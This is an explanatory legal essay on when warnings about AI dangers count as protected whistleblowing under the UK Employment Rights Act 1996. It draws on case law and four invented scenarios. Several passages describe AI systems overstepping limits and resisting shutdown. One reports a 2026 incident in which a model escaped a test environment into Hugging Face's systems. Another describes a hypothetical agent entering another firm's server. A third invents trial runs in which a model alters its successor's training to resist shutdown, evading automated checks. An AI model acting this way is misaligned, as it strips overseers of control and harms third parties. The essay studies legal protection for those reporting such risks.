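# When AI safety concerns count as protected whistleblowing in UK law

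## What the Act protects and why AI safety concerns test it

British law treats whistleblowing as a matter of employment rights. The Employment Rights Act 1996 gives workers a claim against an employer who punishes them for passing on certain kinds of information, and Part IVA (sections 43A to 43L) sets out which information counts and who may receive it. The statutory term for whistleblowing is "protected disclosure". Most of its definition is in section 43B, which defines a "qualifying disclosure" as a disclosure of information that the worker reasonably believes is made in the public interest and tends to show a "relevant failure", meaning one of a fixed list of wrongs or dangers.

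People who build and test advanced AI systems often worry about things that no law forbids. A model might give a novice useful help in making a pathogen, or a developer might rush its tests. An employee who raises such a concern with her manager and then loses her job has a whistleblowing claim only if her warning meets the terms of section 43B, which Parliament wrote with oil rigs, ferries and banks in mind.

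### The disasters behind the 1998 Act

Parliament added Part IVA to the 1996 Act after inquiries into disasters and frauds had repeatedly found that staff had known something was wrong. The Labour MP Tony Wright described this pattern in a Commons speech in 1995, recorded in Hansard. The explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988 killed 167 people, and the inquiry found that workers had not wanted to risk their jobs by raising "a safety issue that might embarrass management". The ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people. Wright thought the disaster could have been avoided if anyone had taken employees' concerns about the bow doors seriously. The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) collapsed in 1991 after a massive fraud. The only internal auditor to raise concerns there had been made redundant.

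Guy Dehn, the director of the charity Public Concern at Work, said that an inspector had seen loose wiring before the Clapham Junction rail crash, which killed 35 people, but had not reported it (Wolmar, 1997, *Whistleblowers poised to win legal protection*). Dehn also said there had been five warnings before the Zeebrugge ferry disaster that ferries were sailing with their bow doors open.

A law against reprisals could have helped the rig workers, who kept quiet out of fear, and the BCCI auditor, who was punished for speaking up. It would have done much less at Zeebrugge, where people did give warnings but the ferries went on sailing with their doors open. The law still has that limit. The government's *Whistleblowing guidance for employers*, published on 6 April 2026, tells employers that they have no legal duty to act on a disclosure. They may not, however, punish the person who made it.

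Wright's Bill could only raise the subject, because he introduced it under the ten-minute rule, which gives an MP a short speech and little prospect of a statute. *Background*, a history by the charity Protect, covers the Bill's origins and what followed. Protect, then called Public Concern at Work, had drafted the Bill for Wright with the Campaign for Freedom of Information. Another Labour MP, Don Touhig, introduced a revised version the following year, but the government saw no need for legislation and the Bill never left the Commons. After the 1997 election, the new Labour government backed a third attempt, by the Conservative MP Richard Shepherd. It became law on 2 July 1998, and its protections took effect a year later.

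The resulting Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 works almost entirely by adding text to the 1996 Act. Its first section inserted Part IVA. Other sections inserted section 47B, which forbids employers from subjecting a worker to detriment (any disadvantage short of dismissing an employee) because of a protected disclosure, and section 103A, which makes it automatically unfair to dismiss an employee for such a disclosure. Lawyers still call the whole scheme "PIDA", although the operative words are in the 1996 Act and Parliament has since changed several of them.

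The Act was designed to cover dangers as well as crimes, which matters a good deal for AI. Opening the second reading debate in the Lords, Lord Borrie gave examples of what a worker might come across: companies colluding on prices, fraud, sexual abuse in a children's home, or "a danger to health, safety, or the environment" (Hansard, 1998). Nothing in his speech suggests that a danger must also be unlawful before a worker can safely report it. A minister's or sponsor's speech is weak evidence of what a statute means, and a tribunal will start from the text, but the text also lists danger alongside crimes.

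### What a claimant must prove

Claims go to an employment tribunal. Six things have to be in place, and a claim fails if any one of them is missing.

1. *The person is a worker.* Employees qualify. So do limb (b) workers, who are not employees but contract to do work personally for someone who is not their client or customer (section 230(3)(b)). An extended definition of worker in section 43K brings in agency staff, some contractors, trainees and others, for whistleblowing purposes only.
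2. *The worker disclosed information.* Speech will do as well as writing. A disclosure does not qualify if the person commits a criminal offence by making it, which mostly concerns official secrets and similar material.
3. *The worker reasonably believed that the disclosure was in the public interest.* Parliament added this condition in 2013. At the same time it stopped requiring good faith, so a worker with a grudge can still have protection, though a tribunal may cut the compensation by up to 25%.
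4. *The worker reasonably believed that the information tended to show a relevant failure.* The belief can be mistaken. Lewis Silkin, a law firm, gives the example of someone who reports a colleague for stealing money, not knowing that the colleague had permission to take it.
5. *The worker told someone the Act allows.* Telling the employer is the easiest route, while disclosures to regulators, and still more to the press, have to meet extra conditions.
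6. *The worker suffered detriment or dismissal because of the disclosure.* For detriment, the employer must have acted "on the ground that" the worker made a protected disclosure. For dismissal, the disclosure must be the reason or the principal reason.

The middle elements of this chain (information, public interest and relevant failure) make a disclosure a qualifying disclosure. It becomes a protected disclosure when a worker makes it to a permitted recipient. That alone does not give the worker a claim, since the employer may accept the disclosure without penalising them.

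Section 47B of the Employment Rights Act 1996 makes colleagues, as well as the employer, liable if they retaliate against a whistleblower in the course of their employment. The employer is also liable for a colleague's retaliation unless it took all reasonable steps to prevent it. Only employees can claim unfair dismissal, but a limb (b) worker whose contract the company ends can claim the termination as a detriment.

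The main dispute is often whether the employer acted because of the worker's disclosure. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives an example from the United States. It reports that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her concerns, and she denies the reason it gave. In a similar dispute, a British tribunal would have to decide from the evidence what actually motivated the people who made the decision, much as it would if the warning had concerned a safety risk unrelated to AI.

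A successful claimant can receive unlimited compensation. A dismissed employee can also ask for reinstatement or, within seven days of dismissal, for interim relief that continues their salary until the final hearing. Protection starts on the first day of work.

These rules apply in Great Britain (England, Wales and Scotland). Northern Ireland has its own Order, which the 1998 Act provided for, and the details differ. The relevant failure may happen anywhere in the world, and the law that applies to it may be foreign.

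### The list of relevant failures

Section 43B(1) now contains seven categories. Each covers something that has happened, is happening or is likely to happen:

- (a) a criminal offence;
- (b) a person's failure to comply with a legal obligation (the legal obligation category);
- (c) a miscarriage of justice;
- (d) danger to the health or safety of any individual (the health or safety category);
- (da) sexual harassment, which the Employment Rights Act 2025 added from 6 April 2026;
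- (e) damage to the environment;
- (f) deliberate concealment of information tending to show any of the above.

The list is closed, and it does not include recklessness, unethical conduct, a company's breach of its own policies or risk to society at large. Category (f) covers the concealment of information only if the information is about something in categories (a) to (e), so hiding an AI danger that falls outside those categories does not qualify either.

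But the list also extends beyond illegality, because categories (d) and (e) describe harms without mentioning a breach of any rule. Whistleblowing International Network's *A Tech Workers Guide to Whistleblowing*, a guide to British law written with the charity Protect and The Signals Network, says that wrongdoing need not be illegal, but that unethical behaviour or poor practice may not be enough on its own. It advises workers to name a category and explain how their concern falls within it. For someone worried about an AI model that is lawful to build and sell, the obvious category is health or safety.

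### Why AI is a hard case

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". According to Sayidali and colleagues' 2026 article on Congress, they had two complaints about their position.

 

They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". Ordinary whistleblower law did not help them, because it protects reports of lawbreaking and the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

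One of the signatories, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI that year and risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In Great Britain, section 43J makes such a term void to the extent that it would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, so whether the promise could block a warning would depend on whether the warning met the statutory definition.

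The complaint about illegality fits American law well. The United States has no single federal whistleblower statute, as Sayidali and colleagues explain. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act protects reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but only those made by government employees. Protections for private-sector staff generally cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most state laws protect only reports of legal violations.

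Legislators have since begun to respond. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would extend the "substantial and specific danger" test to people working on AI in private companies. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text, expanded to include contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act also has whistleblower provisions. All three were still proposals in August 2026. California's existing statute, SB 53, protects safety disclosures only where the risk is "catastrophic", which Sayidali and colleagues give as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage.

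The worry also became less hypothetical in 2026, when an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether current American law would have given any protection to an employee who had foreseen the incident and told a government body.

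Section 43B looks generous compared with these statutes. Since 1999 it has covered danger itself, in every industry, even when only one person is at risk. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so the section already applies to some people who share the signatories' concerns. On a quick reading, it gave AI staff in Great Britain the right to warn 25 years before the signatories asked for it.

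That reading may turn out to be right, but a warning about an AI model can be much further from any injury than a warning about a ferry. A ferry's open bow doors are a physical fact, and the people at risk are the passengers on board. The harm from an AI model may require a stranger to misuse it, or may depend on a system that does not exist yet. Often the event has never occurred, and the best evidence is a test score or an expert's estimate of a small probability. If the danger has not already arisen, section 43B requires that someone's health or safety "is likely to be" endangered. Because Britain has no general AI safety statute, the worker may have no broken rule to point to, and the claim then depends mostly on those words.

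### Four example disclosures

Four invented cases illustrate the difficulty, and their facts stay the same throughout. In each, the speaker goes to the company whose AI is in question. The Act makes this kind of disclosure easiest, so the choice of recipient doesn't make the cases hard.

The pathogen test is the closest to a conventional safety warning. A researcher employed in London emails her manager that a model's safeguards failed in 30 of 100 trials, giving a novice useful help towards making a pathogen, and that the model is due for release next week. Her warning is specific, but no one has been hurt, and any harm depends on someone outside the company choosing to use the model's help.

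An agency supplies an evaluator to an AI developer through his own company. He tells the head of safety that the developer cut testing to one week, though its safety framework promises six. A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer publishes how it will test for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. The evaluator alleges that the developer broke its promise on testing time, but does not say that the model is dangerous. His working arrangements raise a separate difficulty, because he has no contract with the developer, and his only contract in his own name may be with his own company.

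The loss-of-control warning concerns a far larger and far less certain danger. An employed researcher tells the board he estimates a 5% chance that letting models train their successors without human review will lead within five years to a system nobody can stop. If he is right, almost everyone could be at risk. But he himself thinks this outcome is unlikely in that time, and the 5% figure rests on his judgement.

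In the escaped agent scenario, a freelance tester tells the company that its AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, left a test environment and entered another firm's server. The event resembles the one at Hugging Face. The tester reports something that has already happened rather than a forecast, but she does not mention any injury. She also has several clients, so she may be in business on her own account, in which case the quality of her information would not help her.

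## What counts as disclosing information

Section 43B protects a "disclosure of information", but the 1996 Act defines neither "disclosure" nor "information", so the courts have had to interpret the phrase. A worker discloses information when she tells someone facts specific enough to be capable of tending to show a relevant failure. She doesn't have to prove those facts, and she may present them as an accusation. But a complaint without such facts doesn't qualify, even if it is sincere.

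### From Cavendish Munro to Kilraine

The courts once seemed to take a stricter view. In Cavendish Munro v Geduld (reported in 2010), an insurance broker's two fellow directors had removed him from the board. His solicitors wrote a letter that proposed a settlement and threatened legal action, but described his complaints only in general terms. The company dismissed him immediately. The Employment Appeal Tribunal (EAT) held that the letter stated his position and disclosed no information.

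The EAT illustrated the distinction with a hypothetical complaint about a hospital. A worker gives information by saying that nobody has cleaned the wards for two weeks and that sharps were lying around yesterday, but only makes an allegation by saying "you are not complying with Health and Safety requirements".

Martin Fodder, a barrister, called the decision the high point of a restrictive approach (Fodder, in *Whistleblowing*). *Whistling to no avail; Protected disclosures post Kilraine v Wandsworth LBC* (2018) makes the related criticism that the case shifted attention from whether the worker reasonably believed a statement showed a relevant failure to whether the statement was "information". Accusations and facts are usually mixed together, so a tribunal that sorts statements into one or the other can reject a good warning because of its tone.

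In *Kilraine v Wandsworth LB* (2018), the Court of Appeal held that a statement can be both an allegation and information. Karen Kilraine, who managed education projects for a London council, had written to a manager about "numerous incidents of inappropriate behaviour towards me, including repeated sidelining". The employment tribunal held that her letter made allegations and so could not contain information. Lord Justice Sales rejected that approach and said that a statement qualifies only if it has enough "factual content and specificity" that it could tend to show a relevant failure. In his view, the EAT in *Cavendish Munro* had meant much the same, and Geduld's letter was too vague.

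Kilraine still lost. The word "inappropriate" could mean almost anything, so her letter did not identify any relevant failure. She also relied on an email saying that her line manager had dismissed her when she reported a safeguarding issue at a school. That email had enough factual content, but it still failed because one manager's unhelpful reply did not tend to show that the council lacked the general safeguarding arrangements the law required.

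A statement's context can supply information that its words leave out. Sales LJ adapted the hospital example to one in which a worker takes her manager to the ward, points to the sharps and says only that the hospital is breaking health and safety requirements. Her statement would qualify, because both of them can see what she is referring to. If an AI tester says "this isn't safe" while showing her manager a transcript of the model's dangerous answers, that should qualify too. She would need to explain that context in her tribunal claim, which Kilraine had not done.

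### When several messages count as one

People rarely put a whole concern into one message. In *Norbrook Laboratories (GB) Ltd v Shaw* (2014), an Employment Appeal Tribunal case, a sales manager had sent three emails during the snow of late 2010. In the first, he asked the health and safety manager whether the company had a policy on driving in snow. In the second, sent later that morning, he said that his team was under pressure to stay on the roads "and it is dangerous". In the third, sent six days later, he told the human resources department that he had spent most of two days driving through snow and knew the danger.

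None of the emails qualified on its own, but the EAT agreed that together they could. A later message can have an earlier one "embedded" in it. It mattered that human resources, which received the last email, must have known about the earlier ones. The company would have had a better argument if human resources had had no reason to know of them. The manager did not have to name the drivers or roads at risk, because conditions changed from day to day.

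Dray Simpson, a bond salesman at Cantor Fitzgerald, also argued that separate messages could together amount to a disclosure. He relied on 37 communications, some of which he said were about "front running", where a trader profits by buying ahead of a client's order. Many were only hints. He had sent colleagues news stories about fraud trials, and in one email he described a trade and added, "There's a name for that practice." In *Dray Simpson v Cantor Fitzgerald Europe* (2019), the Employment Appeal Tribunal judge refused to combine the messages because Simpson had not made clear which ones belonged together or when they had added up to a disclosure. The judge added that messages which do not qualify alone are unlikely to qualify when combined.

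That last remark does not fit well with *Norbrook*, where exactly this happened. The Court of Appeal in *Dray Simpson v Cantor Fitzgerald Europe* (2020) upheld the result but called the *Norbrook* approach "no more than common sense". Whether messages should be read together is a question of fact. The snow emails in *Norbrook* were few, close together and about one danger, whereas the employment tribunal had found that Simpson's real grievance was his commission.

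AI staff often raise concerns in chat threads, where the same problem could arise. A researcher might post test results in a channel on Monday and write to a director on Thursday that the release should stop. If Thursday's message mentions the results, a tribunal can read the two messages together. If it doesn't, and the director never saw the channel, the researcher may have disclosed only her disapproval to him. Adding links to articles about AI risk would not help her, just as the fraud stories did not help Simpson.

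A concern phrased as a question can still disclose information. Simpson asked whether "the following information" raised any issues, and the Court of Appeal thought the tribunal might have been too rigid in treating this as only a query, though he lost on that message for other reasons. The first snow email, by contrast, only asked for advice and contained no information for the company.

### Telling people what they already know

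A worker can disclose information to someone who already knows it, because section 43L(3) of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* defines "disclosure" in that case as bringing the information to their attention. The employment judge in Norbrook likewise held that the manager's emails could qualify even if the company could see that it was snowing.

This matters a lot inside an AI company, where a safety concern is often about something everyone can see. In the shortened testing example, the head of safety may well have approved the cut from six weeks to one. In the escaped agent example, the company may have found the intrusion in its own logs before the tester wrote. That prior knowledge would not stop either message from being a disclosure.

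### Forecasts and expert opinions

Much of what AI researchers fear has not happened yet, so their warnings contain predictions. In Norbrook, the Employment Appeal Tribunal said that a worker must disclose facts, and that an opinion or a state of mind is not enough. Taken alone, this requirement might seem to rule out most forecasts.

But section 43B expressly covers failures that are "likely" to happen. Nobody can observe a future event, so a warning about one has to consist of present facts and an inference from them. If the inference disqualified the warning, the word "likely" would have almost no effect. The better reading is that a prediction qualifies when it comes with facts that support it, but not when it conveys only the speaker's opinion.

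The information disclosed may also include an expert's opinion. The chief executive of a hospital trust obtained a barrister's opinion that it would be unlawful not to consult on changes to cancer services, and the health authority supervising the trust heard about it. According to Employment Cases Update's *Royal Cornwall Hospitals NHS Trust v Watkinson*, the Employment Appeal Tribunal upheld a finding that the trust had dismissed the chief executive for making a protected disclosure. But the barrister was advising on a definite proposal under existing law, which is very different from estimating the odds of an unprecedented disaster.

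The loss-of-control warning can be written in two ways that show where the line probably falls. In the first, the researcher tells the board:

> Letting models train their successors without human review is reckless. I think there is a 5% chance that, within five years, there will be a system nobody can stop.

The second version adds some invented test results:

> In 12 of 60 trial runs, the model changed its successor's training data in ways that made the successor resist being shut down. Human reviewers caught all 12, and our automated checks caught none. Without the reviewers, I expect some of these changes to get through and build up from one model to the next. I put the chance of a system nobody can stop within five years at 5%.

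Both versions give the same estimate, but only the second includes evidence for it. The directors could check the 12 runs and dispute whether they support the 5% figure. The second version should meet the Kilraine test for factual content, but the first probably would not, because its only support is the researcher's own judgement.

The warning he gave is closer to the first version. It identifies a practice and a feared result, but gives no evidence connecting them. He could argue that an estimate from someone who works on these systems is itself evidence, and that the board knew what it was based on. If he had already shown the directors his test results and referred back to them, Norbrook would support his case. No court has decided whether an expert's probability estimate is information by itself, so he would be unwise to rely on that argument. Even with the second version, a 5% chance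 may not meet the separate requirement that the danger be "likely".

The researcher's email about the pathogen test easily counts as disclosing information. In it, she reports that the safeguards failed in 30 of 100 trials, that the model then gave help useful to a novice, and when the model is due for release. Her email is far more like the complaint about the uncleaned ward than the bare allegation. She doesn't have to attach the transcripts or identify a future victim, just as the manager in Norbrook didn't have to say which driver would crash. Her warning involves a prediction about misuse, but it also gives facts that any company's board could act on.

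The other two examples also contain definite facts. In the shortened testing example, the evaluator gives two figures that anyone can compare, and in the escaped agent example, the tester describes an event. What those facts tend to show is more doubtful, particularly for the shortened testing.

### Reports made as part of the job

Safety testers are paid to find and report dangers, so an employer might argue that a tester who reports an alarming result is doing her job, not whistleblowing.

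Part IVA does not distinguish between workers whose duties include reporting and other workers. Section 43B covers "any" disclosure of information that meets its conditions, and section 43C allows a worker to make it to her employer. The cases fit this reading, though none of those discussed here decides the point directly. The manager in Norbrook wrote that he had a duty to care for his team's safety, and the EAT did not treat that as an obstacle. Simpson, as a regulated professional, had a duty to take suspected breaches to the compliance department. His failure to do so counted against him, because the Court of Appeal accepted that it suggested he did not believe in them.

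So the researcher in the pathogen test can still make a qualifying disclosure even if running such trials is her job. But a worker must believe, when she makes the report, that it tends to show a relevant failure and is in the public interest. A tester who uploads a result she thinks is harmless has not made a qualifying disclosure, even if the result later turns out to be alarming.

Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, recommend that legislation expressly protect reports people make as part of their job. They point out that safety researchers, evaluators and red-teamers (who attack a model to find its weaknesses) routinely raise concerns in their work. Without express protection, an employer can say they were "merely doing their job". The guide is written for the United States, where the states do not consistently protect such reports, which lawyers there call "duty speech".

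The case for copying this into British law is weaker, because the Act already seems to cover such reports. An express provision would still give a nervous tester a clear answer without reading case law, and would rule out an argument an employer might otherwise make. It would not help her prove that the company dismissed her because of a particular report, which could be difficult if she had filed hundreds.

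### Investigating, copying files and the statutory exclusions

The Act protects a worker's disclosure of information but not the conduct used to obtain it. The leading case is the Court of Appeal's *Bolton School v Evans* (2006). A technology teacher thought that pupils could hack into his school's new computer system, so he decided to demonstrate it. According to the case note *when is disclosure not disclosure* (2006), he got permission and then disabled some of the network's service accounts from a pupil's PC. The school gave him a formal warning, and he resigned and claimed constructive dismissal.

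In *Bolton School v Evans*, Evans's lawyer argued that the hacking and the report were a single act of disclosure. The court disagreed, holding that "disclosure" has its ordinary meaning. It accepted that the school had warned Evans for "irresponsible conduct" and not for telling it that the system was insecure. The result is harsh for someone who had permission, and uncomfortable for AI testers, who often break into systems to show that it can be done.

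Two exclusions in section 43B narrow the protection. Under section 43B(3), a disclosure does not qualify if the worker commits an offence by making it. For example, a researcher who works with classified government material could commit an offence under the Official Secrets Act 1989 by revealing it.

Section 43B(4) protects legal privilege, the confidentiality of communications between lawyers and their clients. It applies to a person who received privileged information in the course of someone obtaining legal advice. If an AI developer asks its lawyer whether it can lawfully release a model, the lawyer cannot make a qualifying disclosure of what the company told her. The subsection does not apply to a researcher who tested the model herself, because she did not learn the results through a request for legal advice. She may also take her concerns to her own lawyer, since section 43D of the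 *Employment Rights Act 1996* protects qualifying disclosures made in the course of obtaining legal advice.

Suppose a researcher copies a model's files to a personal drive to prove that the model is dangerous, then tells her manager what she has found. Her report may qualify, but under Bolton School the copying is separate conduct. The company could discipline her for the copying if that was the real reason and not a pretext. Section 43J, which voids gagging terms, would not obviously help her, because a ban on taking files home does not stop her from telling her manager about the danger.

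The copying might also be a crime. In Allison (1999), a case noted in the summary of *Regina v Stanford*, the House of Lords held that an insider with permission to see some data can exceed that authority by opening other data. This can be an offence under the Computer Misuse Act 1990. On the wording of section 43B(3), such an offence should not disqualify her later report, because she would have committed it by gaining access to the files, not by speaking to her manager. A tribunal might be reluctant to accept that argument. If handing over the files were an offence, section 43B(3) would plainly exclude that disclosure.

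A worker who takes the risk of copying a model's files may gain very little. The files are mostly numbers that a reader cannot interpret without running the model, so a copy may convey less information than one sentence saying what the model did and how often. The Act does not require the worker to provide proof.

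## When a belief about AI danger is reasonable

A worker must reasonably believe that her information tends to show a relevant failure, but she doesn't have to prove that the model is dangerous. Tribunals ask whether she actually believed this when she disclosed it, and whether the belief was reasonable for someone in her position.

### What the worker has to believe

*Dr Y A Soh v Imperial College of Science Technology and Medicine* (Employment Appeal Tribunal, 2015) explains how little is needed to meet the "tends to show" test. Yeong-Ah Soh, a physicist, received the worst student ratings of 31 lecturers in her department. She responded that other lecturers "spoon fed" their students, and that some students had told her a colleague, Dr McPhail, let them know what would be in his exam. The college investigated McPhail, cleared him, and then dismissed Soh for making the allegation.

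The employment tribunal rejected her whistleblowing claim because she hadn't believed that McPhail was undermining the exam system. The EAT held that the tribunal had asked the wrong question, because believing that something is true differs from believing that information tends to show it is true. A worker may pass on what others have told her without being able to assess it, and she need only reasonably believe that it tends to show a relevant failure.

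An AI researcher can therefore report an alarming test result even if she suspects that a fault in the test caused it. She still treats the result as evidence of danger, and the phrase "tends to show" requires only that.

A researcher's own view of whether the danger is real still matters as evidence of what she believed. Soh damaged her case on this point. Facing dismissal, she wrote in a letter that she had never accused McPhail of improper conduct. Her barrister later told the EAT that the letter was defensive and that she had always believed him guilty, but the EAT thought the tribunal could properly rely on it. A researcher who says under pressure that she was "only asking a question" gives her employer the same argument, that she never held the belief she now relies on.

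Tribunals sometimes ask whether the failure happened and overlook what the worker believed. In *Elena Bibescu v Clare Jenner Limited t/a Jenner's* (2026), an accountant told her firm that the man reviewing her work was disqualified from being a company director. The tribunal looked for proof of an offence or a breach of duty and found none. The EAT held that the tribunal should have decided what she believed and then assessed that belief from her position, without substituting its own view. It sent her detriment claim to a different tribunal.

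### Honest mistakes

The leading authority on mistaken beliefs is the Court of Appeal's decision in *Babula v Waltham Forest College* (2007). Babula, an American lecturer, took over a class in London. Students told him that their previous lecturer, Jalil, had spent lessons on religion and had told Muslim students he wished for a September 11 attack in London. Babula reported this to the CIA and the FBI, and told the college he had done so.

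Babula claimed he had believed that Jalil had committed the crime of inciting racial hatred. The tribunal chairman decided that, at worst, Jalil had incited religious hatred, which was not then an offence. The EAT had held earlier, in *Kraus v Penna*, that a worker could not rely on a legal obligation that did not exist, however reasonable his belief in it. The chairman considered himself bound by *Kraus* and ruled against Babula, and the EAT upheld the result.

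The Court of Appeal reversed the earlier decision and sent the case back for a rehearing. Babula did not have to show that Jalil's conduct amounted to a crime, because a belief can be reasonable even if it is wrong. Guy Dehn of Public Concern at Work told the Law Gazette that the old rule, taken seriously, meant "employees had to seek legal advice before they blew the whistle".

Babula's mistake was about the law, whereas AI staff are more likely to misjudge what a model did or could do. But in *Babula v Waltham Forest College*, Lord Justice Wall said that "reasonable belief" has the same meaning for every category in section 43B(1), including health or safety. Suppose a tester reports that a model copied itself to another machine, and engineers later trace the log entry to a backup program. If a competent tester could have read the log as she did, she should not lose protection because of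 her mistake.

In *Darnton v University of Surrey*, decided in December 2002, the EAT considered whether allegations must be factually accurate to be protected. Darnton, a lecturer, had written to the principal alleging unlawful behaviour by a Professor Gamble, and claimed that the university had dismissed him unfairly. According to Times Higher Education's *Whistleblowers*, the first tribunal accepted that Gamble had upset some of his staff but not that he had criminally harassed Darnton. The tribunal held that the Act did not protect unproven allegations. The EAT found that this was the wrong test. Times Higher Education reported that the belief has to rest on "facts as understood by the worker", whatever a tribunal later finds.

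Parliament required workers to believe that their allegations were substantially true when they went to a regulator or the public, but left that requirement out of section 43B. The EAT therefore would not read it into that section.

It also treated accuracy as relevant. If a worker says he saw something himself and the tribunal finds that he did not, it will doubt that his belief was reasonable. The more direct knowledge he claims, the more it matters whether he believed his own account.

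This is hardest on people who report on their own tests, as *Dr Therese Mary William v Lewisham and Greenwich NHS Trust* (2024) shows. William, a consultant who treated newborn babies, wrote that an audit had found her hospital's rate of a serious bowel disease to be above the national average. The audit, which she had supervised herself, had in fact compared the hospital with high-income countries in general. She also mentioned a "few deaths" linked to a colleague's feeding methods, but the tribunal heard evidence of only one, and nothing corroborated the link. The tribunal held that her belief in a danger was not reasonable, and the EAT found no legal error.

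An AI evaluator could easily make the same kind of mistake. Model test results are usually comparisons with an earlier model, a human novice or a search engine, and an evaluator writing a hurried email may name the wrong one.

### Judging specialists by what they know

Ihab Korashi, a gynaecologist at a Welsh hospital trust, spent years challenging the competence of a consultant known in the judgment as Mr A. In 2006 he told the police that Mr A's gross negligence had caused four deaths. A professor from another hospital reviewed the records and found no connection. Mr A had not operated on three of the four patients.

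The test for reasonable belief is objective, but the tribunal applies it to the worker's own circumstances, including what they know and ought to know. In *Korashi v Abertawe Bro Morgannwg University Local Health Board* (2011), the EAT illustrated this with a hypothetical case in which a healthy young man dies on the operating table during treatment for a sports injury. A lay observer might reasonably believe that someone had breached their duty, but a surgeon who knows the risks of the operation and what happened during it might have no reasonable basis for that belief.

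The EAT added that this "works both ways". A specialist's experience and an insider's knowledge of the organisation entitle their views to respect, but the specialist should look at all the material, including the records, before speaking. If Korashi had not read the patients' records, the tribunal could find his belief unreasonable for that reason alone.

*Korashi* is a less direct authority than its frequent citation suggests. The claimant lost largely because the tribunal found that he had not acted in good faith, which the Act then required. He had also gone to the police and the General Medical Council, so he had to believe that his allegations were substantially true. But the EAT has since applied *Korashi*'s account of reasonable belief to warnings given to an employer.

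*Capeling v TFX Group Ltd* (2026) concerned the health or safety category. A sales manager at a medical device company said that missing contracts with some of its distributors put patients at risk. The company's witnesses said that its standard terms applied where there was no separate contract, and that the missing paperwork had no effect on safety. The tribunal accepted this and held that someone in her job knew or ought to have known about the standard terms. The Employment Appeal Tribunal upheld the decision, partly because her belief was not reasonable for a person in her position.

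Access to internal evaluations can therefore make an AI safety researcher's belief easier or harder to defend as reasonable. She can point to transcripts and failure rates that no outsider has seen, and a tribunal should respect her reading of them. But suppose the company repeated her test with its final safeguards switched on and every attack failed. If she saw those results and ignored them, or could have opened them and didn't, her belief looks much less reasonable. It could still be reasonable if she had a reason to distrust the second test, for instance that it used only attacks the safeguards were trained to block.

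The law is less clear about how far she must look. *Korashi* concerned records that a doctor would be expected to consult, and it does not support breaking into restricted systems to get missing information. Under *Bolton School v Evans*, the company could discipline her separately for doing so. If the company refuses her access to the second set of results, the sensible approach is to judge her on what she could properly see. She would do well to mention the refusal in her warning.

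Suppose a finance worker hears at lunch that the new model "can make bioweapons" and emails her manager about it. She lacks the training to test the claim, but *Soh* allows a worker to pass on information she cannot assess. However, a reasonable belief needs "some evidential basis", as the tribunal put it in *Miss A Arafa v Epsom and St Helier*, and the worker must use some judgement of her own. She has a basis if a member of the testing team told her what the model had done, but very little if nobody knows where the story started. In the second case, her email may also contain too little information to qualify.

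Suppose a safety researcher and a colleague in finance both repeat a story they heard at lunch about a test result. The researcher would find it harder to show that her belief was reasonable, because she could have asked for the results and would know what to ask the people who ran the test.

### When experts disagree

Medical records could largely settle the dispute about Korashi's patients, but no comparable evidence can yet settle whether future AI systems will escape human control. People with similar training reach very different answers from the same evidence. The cases discussed here don't establish how a tribunal should judge whether a belief is reasonable in these circumstances.

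The tribunal has to decide whether a competent person with the worker's knowledge could hold the belief, not whether the belief is correct, so the best approach is not to choose between the experts. *Bibescu* supports this approach because it bars a tribunal from substituting its own view for an assessment made from the worker's position. If an employer's chief scientist honestly testified that the risk was negligible, that would show that one reasonable expert disagreed with the worker, but not that the worker's belief was unreasonable.

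An employment tribunal could borrow a test from English negligence law to decide whether a belief about AI danger is reasonable, though it would not have to. Under the *Bolam* test, from a 1957 case, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what he did, even if other doctors would have acted differently. The House of Lords later added, in *Bolitho*, that the supporting opinion must have a logical basis. This test would fit *Korashi* well. A worker could rely on a respectable minority view as long as she could explain it and had dealt with the evidence against it.

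Tribunals may simply defer to the employer's experts. In *Capeling*, the tribunal accepted the company's evidence that there was no danger and inferred that the claimant should have known there was none. But she had never explained how a missing contract could hurt a patient. An AI researcher who can set out each step from a test result to an injury is in a stronger position, even if the company disputes one of the steps.

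### Published warnings as evidence

A worker can also support her belief by showing that informed people share it, or that something similar has happened. The staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who signed the "Right to Warn" letter in 2024 had inside knowledge of the technology, and they feared dangers that no law yet forbade. The 2026 escape of an OpenAI model into Hugging Face's systems, which Sayidali and colleagues describe, would help a worker who feared that an AI agent might get past its restrictions, because her employer could no longer call that fear fanciful.

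Her employer's own documents may be more useful. If its safety framework lists AI help with making pathogens as a severe risk and commits the company to testing for it, the company would struggle to persuade a tribunal that no reasonable employee could worry about that risk. It would also struggle to dismiss fears about loss of control as unreasonable if it had published a risk report admitting gaps in its monitoring. The employer could reply to another developer's document by saying that it reflects only that competitor's views.

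Employers can fairly reply, though, that a general fear does not make a particular claim reasonable. A company may test for a danger because it doesn't know whether its models pose it. Those who signed the 2024 letter wanted freedom to raise concerns, and their worry doesn't show that any given model is unsafe. If the company had published an assessment rating a model's risk as low, an employee who claimed that the same model was about to cause a disaster would also have to explain why she rejected that assessment.

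*Korashi* supports this reply. Korashi's general concern about Mr A had some basis, since a team from the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists had recommended that Mr A retrain for two years. But that did not make it reasonable to blame him for four deaths. Similarly, published warnings can show that a kind of danger deserves to be taken seriously, but the worker needs further grounds for connecting it to her employer's model or practice.

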